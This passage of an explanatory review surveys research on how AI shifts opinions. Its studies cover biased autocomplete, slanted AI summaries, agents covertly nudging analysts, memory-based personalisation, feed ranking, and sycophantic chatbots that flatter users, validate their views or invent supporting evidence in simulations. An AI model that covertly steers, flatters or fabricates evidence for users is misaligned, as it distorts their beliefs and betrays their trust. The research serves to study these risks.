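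Linch still gives more weight to the lack of visible effects elsewhere, and places today's AI between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at influencing people in the broad sense. The Reddit case doesn't count strongly against that judgement, because people on the forum had asked for counterarguments, so the AI never had to win their attention. But it does show that people can fail to notice an AI persuader even where they expect someone to argue with them.

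## Can AI shift opinions when nobody asks it to persuade?

People mostly use chatbots for tasks such as drafting a letter, looking up a fact or analysing data. The AI can influence their opinions along the way, even though they didn't ask for its view or expect an argument. Kalla's covert chatbot had little effect, but other experiments have found clearer effects on people writing about an issue, reading about history or doing a statistical analysis.

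### Slanted writing assistants

Suppose the homeowner writes to her council about heat pump subsidies, using an assistant that suggests how to finish her sentences. When she types "Heat pumps are", it suggests "too noisy for terraced streets", which she reads before deciding whether to accept it.

*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes a 2023 experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. People whose AI assistant made suggestions favouring one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that side as people who wrote without AI, and significantly more likely to say they held that opinion.

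A group led from Cornell University then ran two larger experiments with 2,582 people and published the results in *Science Advances* in March 2026. An earlier preprint, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024), had described the experiments. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing, genetically modified organisms, fracking and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. According to UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*, the assistant leaned left on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and right on fracking and voting rights. Participants' attitudes moved towards the assistant's position whichever way it leaned.

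Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that opinions shifted by roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 12 points on a 0-100 scale. This is close to the effect of a ten-minute conversation with a chatbot instructed to persuade, even though the writing assistant only suggested phrases. The comparison is rough because the topics and participants differed.

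The suggestions also shifted people's attitudes more than similar content shown as static text. One possible reason is that people come to believe what they have written. But attitudes shifted even when people did not accept the suggested text, so this can't be the whole explanation. Suggestions also appear just as writers are deciding what to say, and may keep them from thinking of their own points.

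Most participants did not notice that the assistant was biased. The researchers warned some people about the bias before the task and others afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift. They had expected the warnings to help because similar ones had protected people against misinformation in earlier research. Perhaps a slanted suggestion is harder to resist because it need not contain a false claim for the reader to reject.

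Naaman, the senior researcher, calls this "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The word fits the view that manipulation is hidden influence, although the influence is less clearly hidden when people have been warned about it. Even then, someone who knows that an assistant is biased may be unable to tell how far it has changed her opinion.

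The researchers built these slants in on purpose, so their experiments show how a biased assistant can affect opinions. They don't show how biased the assistants in ordinary use are.

### Slant in factual summaries

A model can have a slant that nobody asked for. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and about student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments.

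Some participants read text from Wikipedia, and others read summaries by GPT-4o. The researchers had told GPT-4o to write as a historian and teacher (the default version), or to take a liberal or conservative perspective. All the summaries were factually accurate. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

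| Text | Average opinion (1-5) | Difference from Wikipedia, converted to a 0-100 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 2.5 points more liberal |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 5 points more liberal |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | 3 points more conservative |

These shifts are small. The default summaries moved the average by as much as if one reader in ten had moved one step on the five-point scale.

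The evidence for the default summaries is also the weakest. When Shu and colleagues analysed liberal, moderate and conservative readers separately, the default version had no statistically significant effect on any group, and a further analysis gave moderate evidence that it had no effect. The liberal framing shifted opinions in all three groups, while the conservative framing had a statistically significant effect only on conservative readers.

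The experiment compared GPT-4o's account with Wikipedia's, which volunteers write and which may have its own slant. GPT-4o's account left readers slightly more liberal than Wikipedia's did, but this result can't show which account was more balanced. GPT-4o did tend to frame a wide range of similar events in a liberal way, even without the instruction to write as a historian, though newer models may differ.

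Karell had expected to find no effect. In PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, he suggests that the summaries had an effect because few people knew much about these events. He thinks summaries of the September 11 attacks would probably have changed nothing.

*Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) found in two experiments that people remembered more facts after reading AI-generated historical summaries than after reading blog posts by experts or Wikipedia articles. Someone who reads an AI summary of a strike may therefore learn more about it, even if the summary's slant slightly changes their opinion of strikes.

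### AI agents in expert work

Professionals might be better protected, because weighing up such choices is part of their job. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 professional analysts worked with Claude Code, the company's AI agent for programming. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, here by writing and running the code for a statistical analysis.

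The analysts evaluated a fictional advisory programme for farms and recommended whether to expand it, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*. They made four choices about method, each between two reasonable options. For example, The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* explains that they could measure productivity as yield per hectare or per unit of cost. The researchers secretly flipped a coin to decide which option each agent would favour. The agent had to argue for that option without misrepresenting the data, and to give it up if the evidence went against it.

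The analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Averaged over the four choices, about 86% picked an option when the agent favoured it and about 14% when the agent favoured the alternative, so the coin flip made a difference of 72 percentage points. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports that agreement was highest on how to measure productivity, at 92%, and lowest on which farms to include, at 81%.

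In some cases, analysts stated a preference before the agent made its argument. They switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other option, but only 6% of the time when it agreed with them. Ordinary second thoughts therefore probably explain few of the switches.

The analysts often adopted the agent's reasons too. Afterwards, 77% used its arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% said the arguments came from the AI. Of those who completed the final questionnaire, 52% felt the recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. The agent had influenced these people about as much as it had influenced those who credited it with the leading role, so their sense of ownership was a poor guide to how independent they had been.

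People can reuse an AI's words without accepting its judgement. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) examines a security centre where an AI drafts reports for analysts investigating possible cyberattacks. Analysts who deleted the AI's recommendation still kept a median of 94.2% of its draft, compared with 97.2% among those who left the recommendation in. The AI labelled 40 alerts uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. The coin flip is therefore the stronger evidence in Anthropic's experiment, because it changed what the analysts there decided as well as how they explained it.

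The agents had less influence on the final recommendation. When they favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when they did not. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that this effect was not statistically significant in the researchers' main analysis. When making their recommendation, the analysts already had numerical results and a threshold the programme had to reach, which left less room for argument. However, the agents' earlier advice on method may have affected those results.

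The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to ordinary work, because the researchers deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences to measure their influence. The analysts who followed the agent weren't making a mistake, since both options were reasonable and it argued honestly for one of them. By the definitions used so far, much of this was persuasion. But the analysts had no reason to suspect that their assistant had been made to favour one option, and they mostly heard the case for that option, like a customer of the heat pump manufacturer's chatbot.

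The experiment also could not show whether working with an agent made the analyses better or worse. Eleven other analysts chose to work without one. They took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for the 50 analysts with an agent, and six of the 11 made serious errors of method, compared with three of the 50. But the 11 were less experienced on average, which may explain the differences. The experiment also did not have a human colleague argue for a randomly chosen option, so it could not show whether analysts give way more readily to an AI than to a person.

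### How a view forms during a task

People without a settled opinion often form one from the options and wording in front of them. A writer who has never thought much about fracking needs a next sentence, and an analyst who has never seen the farm data needs a measure of productivity. If the AI offers a sensible one, accepting it takes less effort than thinking of another and comparing the two. Obozrevatel gives a similar explanation for the analysts, who often started without a position and formed one as they worked.

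People who don't know an answer can be quick to accept an AI's suggestion. TecnoAndroid describes an experiment in which Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro asked 3,132 people difficult questions and always let them answer "I don't know". People chose "I don't know" far less often when they saw a deliberately wrong suggestion from an AI. Their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

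An AI can shift people's judgements without giving a reason. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw the answer of an AI with a built-in bias. They changed their answer about 33% of the time when the AI disagreed and 0.3% of the time when it agreed.

Experience may do little to help people notice this kind of influence. The Transmitter describes a study in which researchers showed estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents' valuations followed the listed prices as closely as the students' did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but the estate agents largely denied it and pointed to the property's features and their professional judgement.

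If this account is right, AI should have less influence where people already hold firm views or have a fixed rule to apply. This fits the weaker effect on the analysts' final recommendation, the small effect of Kalla's covert chatbot, and the contrast that Lin and colleagues found between a little-known ballot measure and a presidential election. The result on the death penalty is harder to explain, because many people have held a view on the issue for years. Some of those views may be less settled than they seem, or writing with an assistant may influence people in another way.

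### When many people use the same model

A small slant matters more when everyone gets the same one. If the homeowner's friends each read a different newspaper, the papers' slants may partly cancel out when the friends discuss what they've read. But if they all use one model, its slant shifts their opinions in the same direction, unless the model adapts it to each user's politics.

When research teams use AI agents with the same slant, the result can also be false agreement. Suppose ten teams analyse the same programme, each choosing between two equally reasonable methods, A and B. If each team chooses at random, the chance that at least eight choose A is about 5%. If all ten use agents that favour A as strongly as the agents in Anthropic's experiment favoured their options, the chance rises to about 85%. A minister reading the ten reports would see a near-consensus among experts, even though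 most of the agreement came from one model's preference.

How likely this is depends on whether models share the same leanings, and on politics they do to some extent. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that found most larger models lean slightly left on average, although models differ and a single model may lean right on immigration and left on reproductive rights.

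The evidence on methods of analysis is mixed. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) compares how two agents changed their analyses when their instructions favoured one hypothesis. Across 193 modelling decisions, the two agents' changes were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). Teams that use different agents may therefore avoid some of the false agreement that could arise if they all used the same one.

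But Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, found a weakness in models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. They asked 11 models to write code that predicts, for instance, which children would be at risk if a child-welfare agency did not step in. Some children in the agency's past records did well because it had helped them, so a program trained on all the records can rate similar children as low-risk. The agency may then leave those children without help. One remedy is to train only on cases where the agency did not intervene.

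When given no hint about this problem, none of the six older models dealt with it in the child-welfare and healthcare tasks. The five newer models dealt with it in 23% of their child-welfare answers and 2% of their healthcare answers. In 57% of the child-welfare answers, they mentioned the problem but did not properly fix it in the code. When the instructions spelled out what to predict and how, nearly every answer was right. An analyst who already understands the problem can therefore get good code, but one who leaves the choice to the model will probably get the same flaw as everyone else. Zhang and Coston did not test how many analysts would catch the flaw.

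It is also unclear whether such influence builds up over time. Karell says in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* that the effects of AI summaries are modest but could compound for people who often ask chatbots for facts. His team's study and the experiments with writing assistants measured opinions straight after a single session, so they don't show whether further use would increase the shift or whether it lasts until the next day. Kalla's eight-week experiment suggests that repeated exposure does not always change opinions much, but it concerned a policy on which people had already made up their minds. A similar experiment on unfamiliar subjects, using a model's ordinary slant, would test Karell's concern better.

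## Does tailoring content to the person make it more influential or more slanted?

A model that gives everyone the same slant moves their opinions in the same direction, while one that adapts to its users could give each of them a different account, and perhaps a more convincing one. Personalisation covers three different practices. In targeting, a campaign that knows a homeowner's age and party can write her a message about heat pumps to suit them. A chatbot with a memory can draw on her past conversations when she asks it a neutral question, even if nobody is trying to persuade her. A social media feed can put a post about noisy heat pumps at the top because its algorithm predicts that she will click on it. These practices use different data for different purposes, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

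### Targeting a persuasive message

The best-known evidence for targeting comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant defended a randomly assigned side for about ten minutes against either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

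GPT-4 with these facts was clearly more persuasive than human opponents without them. The odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher. In a simpler analysis, the advantage was 0.36 points on the five-point scale, equivalent to about 9 points on a 0-100 scale.

But this comparison changes two things at once, because the opponent is an AI and also has personal data. Isolating the effect of the data requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. The study originally reported a significant difference here too, but *Author Correction* (2026) withdrew that claim because of a calculation error. The odds were 48.7% higher with personal data, but the margin of error runs from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher, so targeting may have had no effect in these debates or may have more than doubled the odds. Human opponents who received personal data did no better than those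 who didn't.

Argyle and colleagues made the direct comparison with more people, in two experiments with 1,862 and 1,819 Americans. GPT-4 argued against participants' existing views on immigration or on how schools handle controversial subjects. Some participants read a generic message, while others read one written using their age, gender, race, religion, marital status, income, occupation, education, home town and politics. The various messages and conversations generally shifted attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, and the targeted message was not clearly better than the generic one. The experiments would probably have detected an advantage of 2 points, but could have missed one of 1 point.

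The two studies seem to conflict mostly because they use different baselines. The 81% figure compares targeted AI with people, while Argyle and colleagues compared targeted AI with untargeted AI. When Salvi and colleagues' results are also compared with untargeted AI, neither study shows a statistically significant benefit from targeting. The amount of data can't explain why targeting looked better in the debates, since Argyle and colleagues gave the model more facts about each person.

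The format of the exchange might explain why the results differ. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it had to choose its arguments carefully, and knowing about the listener could have helped. In Argyle and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 could write a full message, and personal data mainly changed the presentation, not the core arguments. If a message already contains the arguments that work on most people, tailoring it adds little.

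Unlike people who only read a message, the debaters also had to defend a side. Doing so tended to strengthen their belief in it, except when they faced GPT-4 with access to their personal data. Targeting might matter more when people argue back, but there were too few debates to show this.

Larger experiments suggest that any benefit from tailoring is small. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, found an average gain of 0.4 points from targeting across 707 political issues. Pooling earlier research adds little evidence, because only one of the studies reviewed in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* explicitly used personalisation.

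Targeting can also backfire when the data are wrong. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested AI-written donation appeals in two studies. Appeals tailored to the wrong type of recipient did worse than generic ones in both studies, while correctly tailored appeals did better than generic ones in only one. A campaign with outdated records could therefore do better by sending everyone the same message.

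### Answering a person's own doubts

Age and party are poor predictors of why a particular person doubts something. If the homeowner is worried about noise, a useful reply addresses noise, whatever her age. Responding to a person's own reasons is the most promising use of tailoring, and it can make people's beliefs more accurate, as it did when Costello and colleagues had a model answer people's reasons for believing a conspiracy theory.

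That experiment and the later ones on the attacks on Trump and Kirk can't show how much the tailoring contributed, because the comparison groups got an unrelated chat or a fact sheet instead of an untailored conversation. A cleaner test would give everyone a message of the same length and vary only whether it addressed the reader's own reasons or someone else's.

Hackenburg and colleagues came close to such a test when they gave the model some participants' explanations of their views in advance. The gain was small, but answering people's doubts may still matter. People usually raise their doubts during a conversation, so the model could answer them even without the advance information.

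A chatbot can also match an explanation to what a person already knows. It might explain a heat pump to a homeowner as a fridge running in reverse, and discuss refrigerant pressures with a heating engineer. This could help both judge the answer for themselves. But the experiments on targeting measured attitudes and donations, so they don't show whether tailoring improves understanding.

### Chatbots that remember their users

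Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy tested how ChatGPT's memory changes its answers about politics. Between October 31 and November 3, 2026, just before the US midterms, they recruited 160 people in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension used each person's own account to ask the same kinds of questions about the candidates' positions, the current administration, whom to vote for and local election news. It asked each question twice with memory on and twice with memory off.

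Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), without being told which answers were generated using memory.

ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so answers with and without memory would differ even if memory had no effect. The researchers therefore measured how much two answers differed when the memory setting stayed the same, and how much more they differed when it changed. The extra difference was 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. It was largest for local election news, where answers with and without memory differed by at least a point 38% of the time, compared with 24% for two answers with the same setting.

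The answers also moved slightly towards the user's own party. Turning memory on moved the answer at least a point closer to that party in 19% of cases and at least a point further away in 14%. The political leaning of the sources ChatGPT cited did not change, and neither did its tone towards the candidates. The slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised. For example, turning memory on for Democratic users reduced the share of answers that named the Republican candidate first, from 56% to 48%.

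Princeton CITP repeated the audit about a week after the election with 167 people from the same states, and changed some questions to the past tense.

| | Before the election | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| Difference due to memory, beyond normal variation (standard deviations) | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Shift towards the user's party (standard deviations) | 0.10 | 0.08 (not statistically significant) |
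| Voting-advice answers that picked a candidate | 2 of 576 | 34 of 616 |

Memory doesn't explain why ChatGPT picked candidates more often after the election, since the 34 answers were split evenly between memory on and memory off. The cause might be that the election was over, or that the wording had changed to whom the person *should have* voted for. Either way, explicit advice was rare before the election, when it could have affected how people voted.

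The slant that all users shared seems to have been much larger than the slant that depended on memory. On news questions repeated in both audits, the answers leaned Democratic by about 0.9 points. This figure is less certain than the comparison between memory settings because it depends on where the AI judges place the neutral point. An accurate report of an unpopular policy may also look slanted against the party responsible. But an audit that only compared users would miss any slant they shared.

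Both audits are preliminary, and they measured chatbots' answers rather than changes in users' beliefs. They may also understate personalisation, because a chatbot can often see a user's name and approximate location even with memory off. Before the election, ChatGPT reported past conversations about politics for 41% of participants. If the whole shift towards the user's party came from that group, its average shift would be about 0.24 standard deviations. In the second audit, ChatGPT reported such conversations for 50% of participants. The researchers expect it to become more able to personalise political answers as people keep their accounts through several elections.

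### Feeds ranked by predicted interest

Social media platforms rank posts largely by predicting which ones each user will click on, like or share. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed and found that the ranking showed people more tweets attacking the other political side. Those tweets also made readers feel worse about that side.

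The first large experiments found no detectable effect on political attitudes. During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta to change what consenting users saw on Facebook and Instagram. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that people given a chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, but less uncivil content on Facebook. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues tested a feed with fewer posts from sources that shared the user's politics. Neither change had a detectable effect on polarisation.

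One possible reason is that these changes were too blunt. A chronological feed removes some hostile posts and adds others. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that changed only people's exposure to hostile posts. It involved 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) in the summer of 2024. A language model scored political posts for features such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence. For a week, a browser extension moved the worst-scoring posts down some people's feeds and added more of them to other people's.

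People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-degree scale than their control group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Anger and sadness changed by about 4 to 5 points out of 100 while people were using the feed, but the researchers found no effect on emotions in the survey afterwards. The number of likes, reposts and visits did not change significantly. The effects on warmth are small, and they are uncertain because their margins of error nearly reach zero. However, they went in opposite directions, as expected if the posts were the cause.

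Another possible reason for the null results is that turning an algorithm off doesn't undo its earlier effects. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved political opinions to the right by 0.12 standard deviations. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable. Party loyalty and hostility between the parties did not change. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these outcomes.

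The accounts people followed help explain the difference. With the algorithm on, they started following more conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in their chronological feeds. People who had used the algorithm for years may already have been following such accounts, so turning it off changed less. But people who had chosen a chronological feed before the experiment may also have reacted differently because of other traits, such as wanting more control over what they saw.

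X's algorithm increased the conservative share of political posts for both Democrats and other users, so personalisation alone can't explain the shift to the right. An algorithm can fit posts to individual interests and still tilt everyone's feed in the same direction. Even so, Democrats' opinions seem to have changed little.

Feeds on other platforms may not have the same effects. In experiments on YouTube, brief exposure to slanted recommendations had limited effects on polarisation (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*). For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) collected more than 280,000 recommendations and found that Democratic and Republican accounts were unevenly exposed to partisan content. But the accounts were dummies with no real viewers, so the study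 could not measure any effect on beliefs.

Ranking can also help readers' judgement. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit over six months around the 2024 US election, with 9,386 people. Together, the rankings reduced hostility between the parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. Time spent fell slightly on Facebook and Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X, so showing less divisive content did not always reduce the time people spent on a platform. The experiment changed feeds only on desktop computers. Changing them for everyone on a platform, including on phones, might have a larger effect.

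One of the five rankings used personalisation to broaden what people saw. It added news matched to each person's interests, from 95 credible outlets with varied politics. Hostility fell by 0.044 standard deviations, but people did no better on questions about the news. They also reported worse experiences on social media, perhaps because negative news upset them or because the added articles displaced posts they valued.

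## What happens to judgement when AI agrees with its users?

The simplest way to adapt an answer to someone is to agree with her. This requires no data about her age or political party and no memory of past chats, because people often reveal their opinions in their questions. A sycophantic chatbot that recommends the heat pump the homeowner is leaning towards would have recommended a new boiler if she had been leaning towards that.

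An AI that agrees with a user can make her surer than she should be, but the same reply may also mention something she hadn't thought of. Researchers have found evidence of both effects.

### How training on approval produces sycophancy

When developers train a chatbot on people's choices between answers, they commonly use those choices to build a second model, called a preference model, that predicts which answers people would choose. The chatbot then writes new answers, the preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

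Suppose an AI writes the homeowner two equally well-written answers. In one it agrees with her plan, and in the other it advises her to insulate the house first. If people choose the agreeable answer 55 times out of 100, the preference model learns to score agreement slightly higher, and repeated training can turn this into a habit of agreeing. This can happen even if the people choosing don't want flattery, because they may be unable to check which answer is right.

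Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, add that most of these data record what people like at the time, which may not be good for them in the long run. They tested a preference model trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers, and found that it sometimes favoured the answer more likely to distort a user's beliefs or take over her decisions. Updates can also make a model more sycophantic. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that it described as "noticeably more sycophantic", as Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) recount in *The AI's Poker Face*.

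Training on approval may not be the only reason models agree with users. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, suggest that a model may treat a user's guess as a request for supporting examples, or may favour replies consistent with what the user has already said. They cite tests of seven families of models, in which a simple statement of opinion led the models to agree with incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average.

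### Evidence chosen to fit a guess

Batista and Griffiths built a mathematical model of how a chatbot's agreement affects a perfectly rational person. She sees some evidence and tells the chatbot her guess. The chatbot gives her an example that fits her guess, whereas an impartial source would ignore her guess when choosing one. She doesn't know this, so she treats the example as independent evidence and updates her belief using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for how far evidence should change a probability. She then guesses again, and the process repeats.

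For example, suppose a hidden rule determines which sets of three numbers, or triples, are allowed. Two rules are possible, and both are equally likely at first. The narrow rule allows 10 triples, and the broad rule allows those 10 plus 90 others. A user guesses the narrow rule, and the chatbot shows her one of the 10 triples that fit it.

She assumes that the chatbot picked this triple at random from all those the true rule allows. Her chance of seeing it would then be 1 in 10 under the narrow rule and 1 in 100 under the broad rule. She concludes that the narrow rule is ten times as likely as the broad one, so her confidence in it rises from 50% to 10/11, or 91%. If she names the narrow rule again and gets another triple that fits, her confidence reaches 99%. But the chatbot would have shown her triples like these under either rule, so she has learned nothing about which rule is true.

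Suppose that half of a large group of users name the narrow rule and half name the broad one. Those who name the narrow rule become 91% confident in it. Those who name the broad rule each see one of the 100 triples that fit it. For nine in ten of them, the triple breaks the narrow rule, so their belief in that rule falls to zero. For the rest, the triple fits both rules, and their belief in the narrow rule rises to 91%. The average belief in the narrow rule among those who named the broad one is therefore 9%.

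The group's average confidence in either rule is still 50%, halfway between 91% and 9%. Users are now 91% confident, on average, in whichever rule they named, but the group is no closer to the truth. Batista and Griffiths prove that the same holds for any set of possible rules, as long as people name each rule with the probability they assign to it. An impartial chatbot would have helped, because if the broad rule were true, a single random example would have let nine out of ten users rule out the narrow one.

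The only mistake users make in this model is to assume that the chatbot chose its examples impartially. They are not biased towards their own ideas.

### Testing the model on a number puzzle

Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people, using a version of the psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle. Participants saw the triple 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, they told a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 their guess and how likely they thought it was to be right, from 0 to 100. The chatbot gave them a new triple between rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five chatbot versions.

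| Chatbot's instructions | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Show random even numbers | 29.5% |
| Show triples that contradict the guess | 14.1% |
| Be enthusiastic and validating | 11.8% |
| Show triples that fit the guess | 8.4% |
| Run the game, with no instructions on choosing triples | 5.9% |

People who used the ordinary chatbot, which had no instructions on choosing triples, did about as badly as those whose chatbot deliberately confirmed their guesses. Their confidence rose by 5.4 points, compared with 9.5 points for people using the confirming chatbot. Most people who saw random triples also failed to find the rule, but their confidence fell by 56.8 points on average, so they were less likely to end up sure of a wrong answer.

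Random triples helped more than contradictory ones, probably because random even numbers can rule out many similar guesses at once. A contradictory triple such as 2-8-14 rules out "each number goes up by two" but suggests the similar guess "the numbers go up in equal steps".

Some of the differences in the table may be due to chance, including the one between contradicting and confirming triples. Drop-out was also uneven. In the random group, 16.1% of people gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. Even if all of those people had failed to find the rule, the random group's success rate would have been about 25%. A more serious limitation is that nobody did the puzzle without a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether the ordinary chatbot left people worse off than they would have been alone.

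### Runaway belief in simulated conversations

Some people become convinced of bizarre ideas over long conversations with a chatbot. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe. A group called the Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses simulations to test whether sycophancy could cause such delusions even in someone who reasons perfectly.

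The simulated user is unsure whether a claim is true, such as that vaccines are safe, and starts by giving it a 50% chance. In each round, she says whether she thinks the claim is true, and her chance of saying yes equals her current belief that it is. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, making up evidence if necessary.

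She assumes every report is impartial, so each one multiplies the odds of the side it supports by 1.5 (60 divided by 40). She needs only 12 more reports for the false side than for the true side to become more than 99% sure of the falsehood. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic delusional spiral.

The simulations covered 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot. When every reply was sycophantic, half the users ended up sure of the falsehood and half sure of the truth, depending on which opinion they had stated first. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, spirals were significantly more common than with the impartial chatbot. A chatbot that invented evidence at random also misled users, but less often, because the invented evidence did not build on what users had said.

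Requiring the chatbot to report only real evidence made spirals less common but did not eliminate them. When the user states the false opinion, an impartial chatbot would report evidence for it 40% of the time. A sycophantic but truthful one would do so 64% of the time, because it can support the false opinion unless both pieces of evidence point towards the truth, which happens 36% of the time.

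A user who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic also fared better. If it agreed with her nearly all the time, she noticed and stopped relying on it. But moderate sycophancy was harder to detect, and it still caused more spirals than an impartial chatbot did. Making the chatbot truthful as well didn't solve the problem, because selectively chosen truths gave her fewer signs of sycophancy than made-up claims did.

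These results depend partly on the simulated user having no other source of information, such as a doctor or a friend, and giving full weight to every reply for up to 100 rounds. She also starts out only 50% confident of the truth, and Chandra and colleagues found that spirals were less common when she started out more confident. The simulation shows that perfect reasoning does not prevent a spiral, but it can't show how often real people have one. They may be more vulnerable than the simulated user because they enjoy being right, or less vulnerable because they ignore much of what a chatbot tells them.

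### Personal conflicts and political views

When people ask a chatbot about a quarrel, its agreement can also affect the other person involved. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models on 11,587 requests for advice and descriptions of behaviour. On average, the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. The test included 2,000 Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly, chosen because the forum had decided that they had. The models sided with the writers of these posts 51% of the time.

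Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute where most Reddit users had judged them to be wrong, and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an approving or disapproving chatbot.

People who discussed a real conflict of their own with the approving chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than those who talked to the disapproving one. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Making the reply sound warmer, or telling people that a human had written it, did not significantly change these effects. One possible explanation for the effects is that the approving replies were less likely to mention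 the other person's point of view.

The study had no neutral reply or group without AI, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. So it's unclear how much of the difference came from approval making people surer of themselves and how much from disapproval making them doubt themselves. Nobody had judged who was at fault in the real conflicts, and some of the people who felt less need to apologise may have been right. The imagined disputes at least had the Reddit verdict as an independent standard.

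*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on the political views of 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, people discussed gun control with an ordinary chatbot, one told to validate their views or one told to question them, while a control group chatted about cats and dogs. The second covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

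Short conversations with a chatbot that validated people's views made those views more extreme and more certain, and a chatbot that questioned their views had the opposite effect. People also rated themselves further above average on qualities such as intelligence and empathy after talking to the validating chatbot. They saw the validating chatbot as unbiased and the questioning one as highly biased.

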